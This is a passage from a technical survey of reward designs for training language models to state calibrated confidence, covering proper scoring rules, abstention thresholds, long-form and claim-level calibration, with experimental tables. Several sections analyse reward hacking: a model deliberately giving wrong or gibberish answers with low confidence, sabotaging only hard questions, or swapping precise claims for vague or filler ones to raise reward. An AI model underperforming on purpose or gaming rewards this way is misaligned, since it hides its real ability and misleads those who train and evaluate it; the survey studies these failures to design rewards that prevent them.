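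| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

A smaller weight on the log score lowers the break-even point but never removes it. The log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so it always outweighs the reward of 1 on questions the model is unlikely enough to get right.

Clipping, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues used to avoid the log of zero, also helps here. If the program clips confidence to between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, the log term can favor a wrong answer over a right one at the same confidence by at most $k\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The reward of 1 for a correct answer offsets this as long as $k$ is at most $1/\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With a floor of 1/203, $k$ can be as high as $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. With the same floor but $k = 1$, a deliberate wrong answer would still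 earn a higher expected reward on any question the model has less than roughly a 65% chance of getting right. More generally, Damani and colleagues' guarantee for RLCR extends to any bounded proper scoring rule, provided that the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the rule's range.

### When a reward cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues call the problem "confidence reward hacking" and work out exactly which rewards are free of it. They require two things of $f(c)$ and $g(c)$, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Stating the true probability must be a best response, and the best attainable average must not fall as the model's chance of being right goes up. They prove that a reward with smooth $f$ and $g$ meets both requirements if and only if

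$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

where the values at 0 are limits as confidence approaches zero.

The equation makes the slope of the average reward zero at $c = p$, and the sign condition makes that point a maximum. It also means that $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls. The last condition rules out deliberate errors. When the stated confidence is optimal, the best average reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this difference is smallest at zero, so we only need to check it there.

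RLCR passes with nothing to spare, because $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0. With $k = 2$, $f(0)$ is −1 and $g(0)$ is 0, so the reward fails. The unclipped log score fails for any weight. RLVR passes, but only in the weak sense. (If the expression above is strictly negative, the true probability is the only best response.)

A designer can also leave a margin between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, combines correctness with a Brier penalty so that a wrong answer never earns more than −1, however low its confidence. It rewards abstentions separately, based on how reliable the other answers in the sampled group were.

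A reward that fails the test can favor giving up some of the time as well as giving up completely. Suppose $k = 2$ and the model has a 20% chance of answering some kind of question correctly. If it makes a real attempt every time and states 20% confidence, its reward averages −0.12. If it makes a real attempt only half the time, writes gibberish otherwise and always states 10% confidence, its reward averages −0.08 and it is still perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues use this kind of mixed strategy to show that sabotage can be partial, and warn that it may be hard to detect. If a model abandons only its hardest questions, its overall accuracy can still rise during training.

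### What happened to small models

Damani and colleagues had tried gameable rewards without finding clear evidence of gaming. Tan and colleagues did find it. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with rewards on both sides of the line and compared its accuracy with that of correctness-only training. The data came from HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and from two mathematics collections, Big-Math and the harder DeepMath-103K. The model sampled 16 answers to each test question:

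| Reward | HotpotQA, both key paragraphs | One key paragraph missing | Both missing | Big-Math, hardest third | DeepMath, easiest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log, $k=1$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
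| Correctness + Brier, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log, $k\approx0.19$ | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 53.3% |
| Correctness + Brier, $k=1$ (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |

Rewarding calibration alone destroyed accuracy, as the theory predicts. On the modified HotpotQA, the gameable mixtures did the most damage on the hardest questions. With $k = 2$, the model lost 16% of its right answers under the Brier mixture when both key paragraphs were present and 54% when both were missing. The log mixture did more harm than the Brier mixture, in line with its higher break-even point. On the original HotpotQA, where the model gets about 65% right, neither mixture lowered accuracy by much more than a percentage point.

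The results didn't always match the break-even points. With $k = 2$, the model should give up on any question it gets right less than 50% of the time, yet it lost almost no accuracy on the hardest third of Big-Math, where it averages 32%. That average may combine questions it nearly always gets right with questions it nearly always gets wrong, in which case giving up on the latter would barely lower accuracy. But on DeepMath, both mixtures wiped out accuracy even on the easy questions. This is likely because the model was less accurate early in training, when giving up on everything earned the most reward. Once a model stops attempting answers, it produces no right ones for training to reinforce.

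Some of these deliberate wrong answers amount to abstaining, which can be useful. By the end of training, the 3B model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0, which the program graded as wrong. For a user who prefers no answer to a guess with a 20% chance of being right, that reply is an improvement. Tan and colleagues describe how to deliberately design a reward that favors abstaining on hard questions. The $k = 2$ reward has two problems. Its designer may not have meant to set a threshold for abstaining, and "Unknown" earns the same reward as a made-up answer.

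Tan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, and report that the results largely agreed with the theory. Those runs were shorter and covered less. Qwen 3 trained on the modified HotpotQA and DeepMath, and Gemma only on the modified HotpotQA, for 60 steps compared with 500 for the 3B model. Gemma's training was also so unstable that it needed a different algorithm and a large extra reward for correct formatting.

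### Announcing the price of a mistake

Rather than asking for a confidence, one can tell the model how much a mistake costs and let it decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a threshold $t$ and state the scoring in the question: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. An attempt then earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

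which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3 and 0.9 makes it cost 9. With $t = 0$ mistakes are free, which is ordinary accuracy scoring. Paying $t$ for an abstention and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentives, and Kalai and colleagues find that version easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, one should guess only when more than 75% sure.

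They mean this mainly as a reform of benchmarks. Penalizing mistakes is an old idea in exams, but most benchmarks either don't do it or don't tell the model. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA show how much it can matter what a model is told. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and mostly abstained otherwise. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

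Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated thresholds. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. It helped to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under the usual accuracy scoring with no stated rule, it lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

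### Thresholds inside the RLCR reward

A fixed penalty can also serve as a training reward, but He and colleagues point out that each penalty trains only one trade-off between answering and abstaining. A model that must suit both a quiz player and a doctor needs many thresholds for answering.

Stated confidence makes this possible. Suppose the model states $c$, and the program acts as if the model had answered at every threshold below $c$ and abstained at every threshold above it. Thresholds above $c$ contribute nothing, so the total reward is an integral from 0 to $c$. Give each threshold $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$. A right answer then earns

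$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c-c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\left(-\frac{t}{1-t}\right)dt = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

These are exactly the two RLCR rewards. The factor $1-t$ cancels the steep growth of the penalty near $t = 1$, which leaves the evenly spread users that He and colleagues use to explain the same formula.

Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative, continuous weighting with a finite integral gives a reward that can't be gamed. Conversely, every such reward is a weighted sum of thresholds, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. This also explains the problem with the log score, which corresponds to a weight of $k/t$. The integral of that weight from zero is infinite, and clipping removes the part near zero that makes it infinite.

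### Tilting toward over- or underconfidence

All strictly proper rewards peak at the true probability, but they differ in how steeply they fall on either side. If a model overstates its confidence, it answers at thresholds where it should have abstained, and if it understates its confidence, it abstains where it should have answered. A rule that puts more weight on high thresholds therefore makes overconfidence relatively more expensive. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average loss from misstating the confidence by 0.2 is:

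| Rule | Weight on threshold $t$ | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | All at $t = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | Mostly on low thresholds | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | $2(1-t)$ | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | Equal | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The names in quotation marks come from Tan and colleagues. The hybrid gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The 4 in "Overconfidence-4" is the value of a parameter, and the rule approaches RLVR as that parameter grows.

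This matters because real policies don't always find the reward's peak, and they tend to miss on the side where they lose less reward. After training on Big-Math, the 3B model was most overconfident under the correctness-only reward, slightly less so under the "overconfidence" rule closest to it (with a setting of 1000), and well calibrated under RLCR and the hybrid. The same pattern appeared on the other datasets and models, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many outputs broke the required format.

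A developer most worried about overconfidence might prefer the hybrid for that reason, but it can also lower accuracy, which the theory doesn't predict. On DeepMath, the 3B model's accuracy under the hybrid was 33% on easy questions and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53% and 42% under correctness-only training. The hybrid can't be gamed, so the model had nothing to gain by answering wrong on purpose. The hybrid's steep penalties for confident mistakes may have made the best policy harder to reach in training.

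### Training on thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. A behaviorally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the user's threshold and abstains otherwise.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating the threshold in the prompt. For each training problem they drew $t$ at random between 0 and 1, described the scoring in words that Kalai and colleagues had suggested in 2025, and applied the matching penalty. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold in the prompt. It refused too many questions at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at $t = 1$. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that randomly drawn thresholds add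 to training. The approach may still be workable, since He and colleagues later trained models on explicit confidence targets and report competitive calibration with fine control over the target.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence, and averaged the reward over all thresholds. With evenly spread thresholds, their own derivation led to the RLCR reward. With thresholds concentrated near 0 and 1, it gave a clipped log reward, which is the same, up to a constant, as the safe log mixture in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues also tried estimating confidence without asking the model to state it. Their main training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network called the critic to predict the reward, and they used the critic's prediction at the end of each answer as the confidence estimate.

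They tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration error here is a smoothed variant of ECE that doesn't depend on bins:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Clipped log reward | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 |
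| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Neither confidence reward lowered accuracy, and both made the stated confidence far more useful. For comparison, GPT-5 solved 68% of these problems, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.71. The log reward reduced wrong answers more than the RLCR reward did across the whole range of thresholds. The critic did best on this test, which weakens the case for stated confidence, since PPO already trains a critic.

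The critic's advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the model trained with the RLCR reward had a calibration error of 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the critic and 0.82 for the original model. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge and that it carries over to new fields. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 partly supports this conclusion. But the model got only 6% of these questions right, so an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%.

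Wu and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each step of a written solution. Their training data labelled only the final answer as right or wrong, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number before scoring. Multiplying them hides overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, which is sensible for a failed solution even though the confidence in each step is too high. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to seriously doubt at least one step to reach a figure that low. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. The reward doesn't depend on whether the doubted step is the faulty one, so a model could satisfy it by doubting any step.

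## Confidence in long-form text

A short answer is usually either right or wrong, so one confidence is enough. A biography may contain twenty claims, some that the model knows well and some that it is guessing, and a single confidence doesn't show which are which. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a single number is also ambiguous, because "90%" could be the chance that everything in the text is right or the share of it that is right. If a biography makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%, while the expected share of right claims is 90%.

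Huang and colleagues replace the single number with a distribution, such as a 30% chance that the answer is fully correct and a 50% chance that it is mostly correct. To test such distributions, they introduce ECE-M, which averages the calibration errors for each level of correctness, weighted by how often each level occurs. The distribution removes the ambiguity of the single number, but it still describes the passage as a whole.

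Scoring confidence for smaller units of text shows where the model is uncertain. A model can write a confidence score after each sentence as it generates the text, which takes almost no extra compute, but one sentence can contain both true and false claims. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867" has the right year and the wrong city. Scoring each claim gives the year and the city their own scores, but it requires splitting the text into claims, usually with another model or a special output format.

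### Calibrating the reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a unit by defining calibration in terms of the forecasts a reader makes from the text. In the paper's example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note and uses it to assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses, perhaps 80% to one and 20% to another. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if these forecasts are calibrated. The weakest version of the definition requires this only for the diagnosis the doctor considers most likely, which should, for example, be correct in 70% of the cases where the doctor gives it a 70% probability. The strictest version requires the whole distribution to be calibrated.

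Linguistic calibration is therefore a property of a model and a reader together. Percentages, hedges and lists of alternatives matter only through the forecasts that readers make from them. Calibrated forecasts are meant to improve decisions. Drawing on earlier work in decision theory, Band and colleagues show that a reader with calibrated forecasts can estimate the average loss of a decision rule before seeing any outcomes, and does at least as well by acting on the forecasts as by following other rules in a certain class. The size of that class depends on how strict the calibration is. The weakest version covers choices between giving an answer and saying "I don't know".

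### Distilled summaries, then a simulated reader

In the first of two training stages, called "summary distillation", Band and colleagues turned 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA into requests for a paragraph. Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Anthropic's Claude 2 then merged the eight into one and worded each claim according to how often it recurred. If nearly all the paragraphs gave the same answer and one gave another, the summary might give the first about 90% and mention the second as a possibility. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write such a summary directly. Nobody checked the summaries against the facts, so the model learned to express how much its own samples agree.

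The second stage brings in outside truth. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to answer the original trivia question. The reader consists of two smaller trained models that imitate forecasts by Claude. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability based on the paragraph alone. If $q(y)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the reference answer $y$, the reward is, up to a constant,

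$$R=\ln q(y)-5\,\Bigl|\,1-\sum_{y'}q(y')\Bigr|$$

The first term is the log score, a proper scoring rule. The second is needed because the reader rates each answer separately. Without it, a text could earn a perfect score by making every answer look certain. The program clips $q(y)$ at 0.0001, so the log term cannot fall below about −9.2. A KL penalty discourages text that exploits quirks of the simulated reader.

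One of the trained model's paragraphs concerns the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease. It gives a 70% likelihood to HEXA, which is correct, and 30% to a rival called GAA. Suppose that on questions where the model is torn in this way, its first candidate is right 70% of the time and its second 30%. The possible wordings then earn:

| What the paragraph conveys | Reward if HEXA is right | Reward if GAA is right | Average |
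|---|---|---|---|
| HEXA for certain | 0 | −9.21 | −2.76 |
| 90% HEXA, 10% GAA | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 70% HEXA, 30% GAA | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 50% each | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% HEXA, no rival named | −1.86 | −10.71 | −4.51 |

The accurate split gets the highest reward. The last row shows that stating an accurate 70% isn't enough, because the reward also requires the model to name the alternative. This makes the text more useful when the model knows the alternatives. When it doesn't, the reward is still highest when the chances it gives to the answers it can name add up to 100%, even if the right answer is probably missing. The chances do add up to 100% in the sample paragraphs that Band and colleagues print. One paragraph, about cell biology, gives 70% and 20% to two wrong answers and 10% to the right one.

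### What the reader's reward achieved

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 2 7B dates from 2023 and knew far less than current models. Band and colleagues compared their model with one that they trained by reinforcement learning for correct answers only. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Test | Trained for correctness | After distillation | After both stages |
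|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% / 0.37 | 61.0% / 0.17 | 64.7% / 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.40 | 57.4% / 0.16 | 60.1% / 0.12 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% / 0.36 | 62.5% / 0.16 | 65.7% / 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% / 0.44 | 54.9% / 0.31 | 56.9% / 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% / 0.62 | 38.5% / 0.39 | 38.9% / 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% / 0.60 | 44.5% / 0.30 | 46.8% / 0.27 |

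The gap between the correctness-trained model and the other two exaggerates the benefit. That model states no confidence, so the evaluation treats every answer as 100% certain, and its ECE equals its error rate. Comparing the two stages is fairer, and the reader's reward improved both accuracy and calibration between them on every test. The improvement carried over to science and biomedicine, but an ECE of 0.34 is still poor.

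The researchers also tested the summaries directly by sampling eight paragraphs at test time and having Claude merge them. On TriviaQA, the merged summaries had an ECE of 0.11, the same as the fully trained model. On familiar questions, then, training mostly reduced the computation needed, since the model had to write only one paragraph. On SciQ, the trained model was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for the merged summaries.

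### A number after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, keep the confidence apart from the prose. Their method, LoVeC, trains a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A program can read such scores directly, for instance to remove doubtful sentences. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia or search results and also rates it from 0 to 10. With both numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for a text of $n$ sentences is

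$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{v_i\ln c_i+(1-v_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in sentence $i$, $v_i$ is the checker's rating, and $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ set the scale. If every sentence were wholly right or wholly wrong, this would be the log score. But $v_i$ can be 0.5 for a half-right sentence, so a confidence of 5 can mean either an even chance of being right or certainty that half the sentence is right. The ambiguity that Huang and colleagues found in whole passages returns on a smaller scale.

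The training has two versions, and both start with supervised fine-tuning to teach the format. In the GRPO version, the model samples several complete answers with confidence scores, and a frozen copy of the model checks the facts against the retrieved evidence. In the DPO version, the model first writes an answer without scores, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each sentence. The preferred text uses these ratings as the confidence scores, while the rejected text has the same sentences with random wrong scores.

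The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about entities from real chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations) and tested it there and on two other collections. In the test below, each method scored a fixed text sentence by sentence. Cells give ECE-M, where low is good, and then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, where high is good:

| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
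|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 / 0.09 | 0.241 / 0.01 | 0.237 / 0.05 |
| LUQ (agreement among samples) | 0.215 / 0.57 | 0.295 / 0.64 | 0.232 / 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.152 / 0.51 | 0.258 / 0.56 | 0.259 / 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 / 0.57 | 0.042 / 0.65 | 0.062 / 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 / 0.60 | 0.073 / 0.66 | 0.017 / 0.63 |

LoVeC is far better calibrated than LUQ, an earlier method for long text, and ranks sentences about equally well. On WildHallucinations, the untrained model has a lower ECE-M than the 0.082 of the GRPO version writing its own text, but the untrained model's confidence hardly distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

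LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ in a test on 792 questions with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. LUQ generates several more answers and compares them, whereas LoVeC adds only a few characters per sentence. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so agreement among samples contains some information that LoVeC's stated scores lack.

The choice of reward also affected calibration. On the fixed WildHallucinations text, ECE-M was 0.025 with the log reward, 0.087 with a squared difference and 0.108 with an absolute difference.

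LoVeC's confidence scores transfer only partly to short answers. Its AUROC was about 0.70 on TriviaQA, which it was not trained on. Rewarding Doubt, trained on that dataset with the same base model, reached 0.86.

### "Probably" and the fact-checker

The reader-based reward works only if real readers interpret the wording as the simulated reader does. To score the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a list of phrases with probabilities from a 1990 study of how people understand them. "Likely" and "probable" meant 75%, "good chance" 65% and "possible" 30%. If a model writes "probably" for claims that are right 75% of the time, it is calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 75%, but a reader who takes it to mean 60% will be underconfident by 15 points.

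The human test covered only part of this problem. Crowdworkers read paragraphs for 1,008 questions and were told to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The examples in their instructions used numerical confidences. The workers' confidence correlated only moderately with Claude's (0.63), although average calibration was nearly the same. Band and colleagues note that many of the trained model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave little to interpret, and they leave ambiguous wording and wording suited to particular groups of readers to future work.

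LoVeC's numbers need less interpretation, but the model learns to predict the fact-checker's ratings, so errors in those ratings carry over into its confidence. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 312 sentences, and GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of theirs. When the much weaker Llama-3-8B replaced GPT-4o as the checker in the DPO version, ECE-M on the fixed text rose from 0.050 to 0.098, which was still lower than LUQ's.

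### Safe claims and empty ones

A model can also become calibrated by making less informative claims. "Rory Byrne was born in 1949" is risky, while "Rory Byrne had a profound impact on Formula One" is safe but tells the reader almost nothing. A biography generated by Band and colleagues' model includes a similar sentence. It describes Byrne's profound impact as "certain" but expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland.

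Their reward does discourage leaving out the answer to the training question, because the reader then has no answer to assign probability to and the paragraph receives close to the minimum reward. Nothing similar keeps other details in the paragraph, since the reward depends on only that one question. The effect appears in the biography results, where the model trained only by distillation was almost five points more accurate than the model trained for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of less precise claims that still count as correct, which means that part of the gain in accuracy comes from giving less information.

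LoVeC has less protection. Zhang and colleagues mention informativeness as an additional objective, but the reward code they print includes only a small bonus for factuality and a penalty for malformed scores. Under that code, a fully true sentence with confidence 10 earns about 33.1. A precise sentence that is equally likely to be wholly true or wholly false, with an accurate confidence of 5, earns about 27.7 on average. Because the total is an average over sentences, replacing the precise sentence with a safe one or deleting it raises the reward. Even a deliberate falsehood with confidence 0 earns more than the precise sentence, at 31.6. RLCR removes this weakness with a large correctness reward.

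The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. On WildHallucinations, answers averaged 134 words before training and 131 after GRPO, factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73, and the variety of sentences and vocabulary hardly changed. They also read 100 outputs from each version and found no repeated templates. These checks would catch padding or much shorter answers, but they could miss a change from "born in 1949" to "born in the twentieth century", which takes about as many words. The DPO version is safer by design because the preferred and rejected texts contain the same sentences, so no comparison rewards vaguer wording.

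Rewards for factuality alone have a similar problem, because a model can score well by giving very short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factuality reward that includes terms for detail and relevance for this reason. But rewarding detail can produce padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on the number of supported claims and the total number of claims, and found that it rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but don't address the question. The reward's relevance term was too weak to prevent this. For every training method that produced answers of substantial length, about two fifths of the long answers contained filler.

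### Confidence claim by claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a method called CURE to address both confidence and informativeness. The model reasons about the question, lists separate claims with a confidence for each, and then writes its answer from the claims whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. The final text shows the confidence next to each claim, so readers can see which claims the model is less confident in.

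Most of the training keeps confidence and factuality apart. After supervised examples and a round of GRPO for relevant, checkable claims, the researchers train confidence with DPO. A fact-checking system marks each claim, and another model corrects the confidences and the reasoning behind them but leaves the claims alone. The corrected version is the preferred one. A last round of GRPO then trains the claims, without updating the parts of the output that express confidence. Its reward is

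$$r=\sum_{k}(z_k-\epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim, set at 0.6. A claim with probability $p$ of being supported adds $p-0.6$ on average, so it is worth including if $p$ is above 0.6. Because the reward is a sum, ten claims at 90% earn 3.0 while three certain ones earn only 1.2, and the model has a reason to keep adding good claims. An output that fails a check on relevance, verifiability or consistency with the reasoning earns −1, which is meant to keep out filler. With $\epsilon = 1$ no claim could earn anything, and Liu and Wang found that the model did become too cautious at that setting and covered fewer of the relevant facts.

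They also tried the more obvious approach of adding a Brier term for each claim to a single GRPO reward. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. On FactBench, a test of factual long answers, with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Accuracy of claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| One GRPO reward for both (best version) | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
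| GRPO for confidence only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| DPO for confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then GRPO for factuality | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

Liu and Wang give two reasons why the combined reward failed. As the model improves, most of its claims are true, so high confidence is nearly always rewarded. GRPO also compares whole outputs that contain different claims, and differences in the claims obscure differences in calibration. DPO avoids this by comparing the same claims with different confidence levels.

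Another flaw in the combined reward makes the comparison harder to interpret. The reward adds $1-(z_k-c_k)^2$ for each claim, where $c_k$ is the confidence. If the penalty per claim stayed at 0.6, even a false claim with zero confidence would earn 0.4, so the model could raise its reward by adding such claims. DPO was better at separating true claims from false ones, but its ECE was no better until the last stage. An AUROC of 0.667 is still modest for a method that prints a confidence score beside every claim.

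CURE's gains in accuracy are larger. On biographies, 65.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 47.1% for an earlier method that rewarded precision, detail and relevance together. Its calibration on biographies was worse than the original model's, with an ECE of 0.189 against 0.124. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4% and AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66. On a test that supplies the facts a good answer should contain, coverage stayed close to the original model's. This is more direct evidence than word counts that the answers were not empty.

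### From numbers back to words

Other work from 2026 trains or calibrates confidence scores first, then chooses words to express them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calibrates a confidence signal, looks up matching hedges in a lexicon, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train the model itself in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The model gives each sentence a confidence score, and the main reward is for matching that score to how consistently the model's other samples support the sentence. This target is closer to honesty than a fact-checker's verdict is, but the training still uses outside truth through smaller rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the facts. A separate model then turns the scores into hedges.

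Liu and colleagues split the task partly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and their measure of calibration doesn't penalize repetition. The split also lets a developer change the wording for a new audience without retraining the model. The method kept accuracy steady across ten tasks, and human judges preferred its wording to that of the strongest alternative 96% of the time. They judged how natural, varied, helpful and suitable the hedges were, but not whether a word like "probably" leads a reader to the right probability.

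## Agreement among a model's own answers as a reward

LoVeC and CURE both need a fact-checker, and therefore a reliable source, during training. A reward based on agreement among a model's own answers needs neither. It assumes that a model tends to repeat the same answer when it has learned a fact and to give different answers when it has not.

### From ten samples to one number

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, using a fairly high sampling temperature (a setting that makes the output more random) so that alternative answers can appear. The researcher then groups the answers by meaning and divides each group's size by ten. If six answers are 1932, three are 1934 and one is 1928, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

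The self-consistency of 1932 is its share, 0.6. Semantic entropy uses all the shares:

$$SE=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers would give zero, whether or not the year was correct.

Entropy can change while self-consistency stays the same. If six answers are 1932 and the other four are all different, the self-consistency of 1932 is still 0.6, but the entropy rises to 1.23.

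The hard part is grouping answers that mean the same thing. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) count two answers as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match if the question was about France's capital. A second model judges each pair, and ten answers make 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a semantic entropy estimator that matches earlier ones with 41% fewer samples on average. Other researchers skip the sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy.

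Developers can use these agreement scores to rank pairs of answers for preference training, to choose the questions on which a model should learn to abstain, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. The last use is the riskiest because the policy keeps producing the samples that determine its reward, so it can increase that reward simply by making its answers more consistent. For ranking and abstention, developers usually compute agreement once, before training.

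### Confidence against Wikipedia as a source of preferences

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared preferences based on confidence with preferences based on Wikipedia. This experiment and the two from 2024 described below are dated, since they used small Llama models much weaker than current models. The comparison is still useful because the two versions differed only in how they scored the claims.

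Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people and answered six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, six times per question. GPT-3.5 split every text into separate claims. In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. In the Wikipedia version, a fact-checking model decided whether an article supported the claim. Each text's score was the average over its claims, and DPO trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair.

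The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per text, followed by the share that were right:

| Model | Source of preferences | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | None | 13.8 / 12.2 (57%) | 10.8 / 6.3 (63%) |
| Llama-1 | Confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 (78%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64%) |
| Llama-1 | Wikipedia | 14.8 / 3.8 (81%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (71%) |
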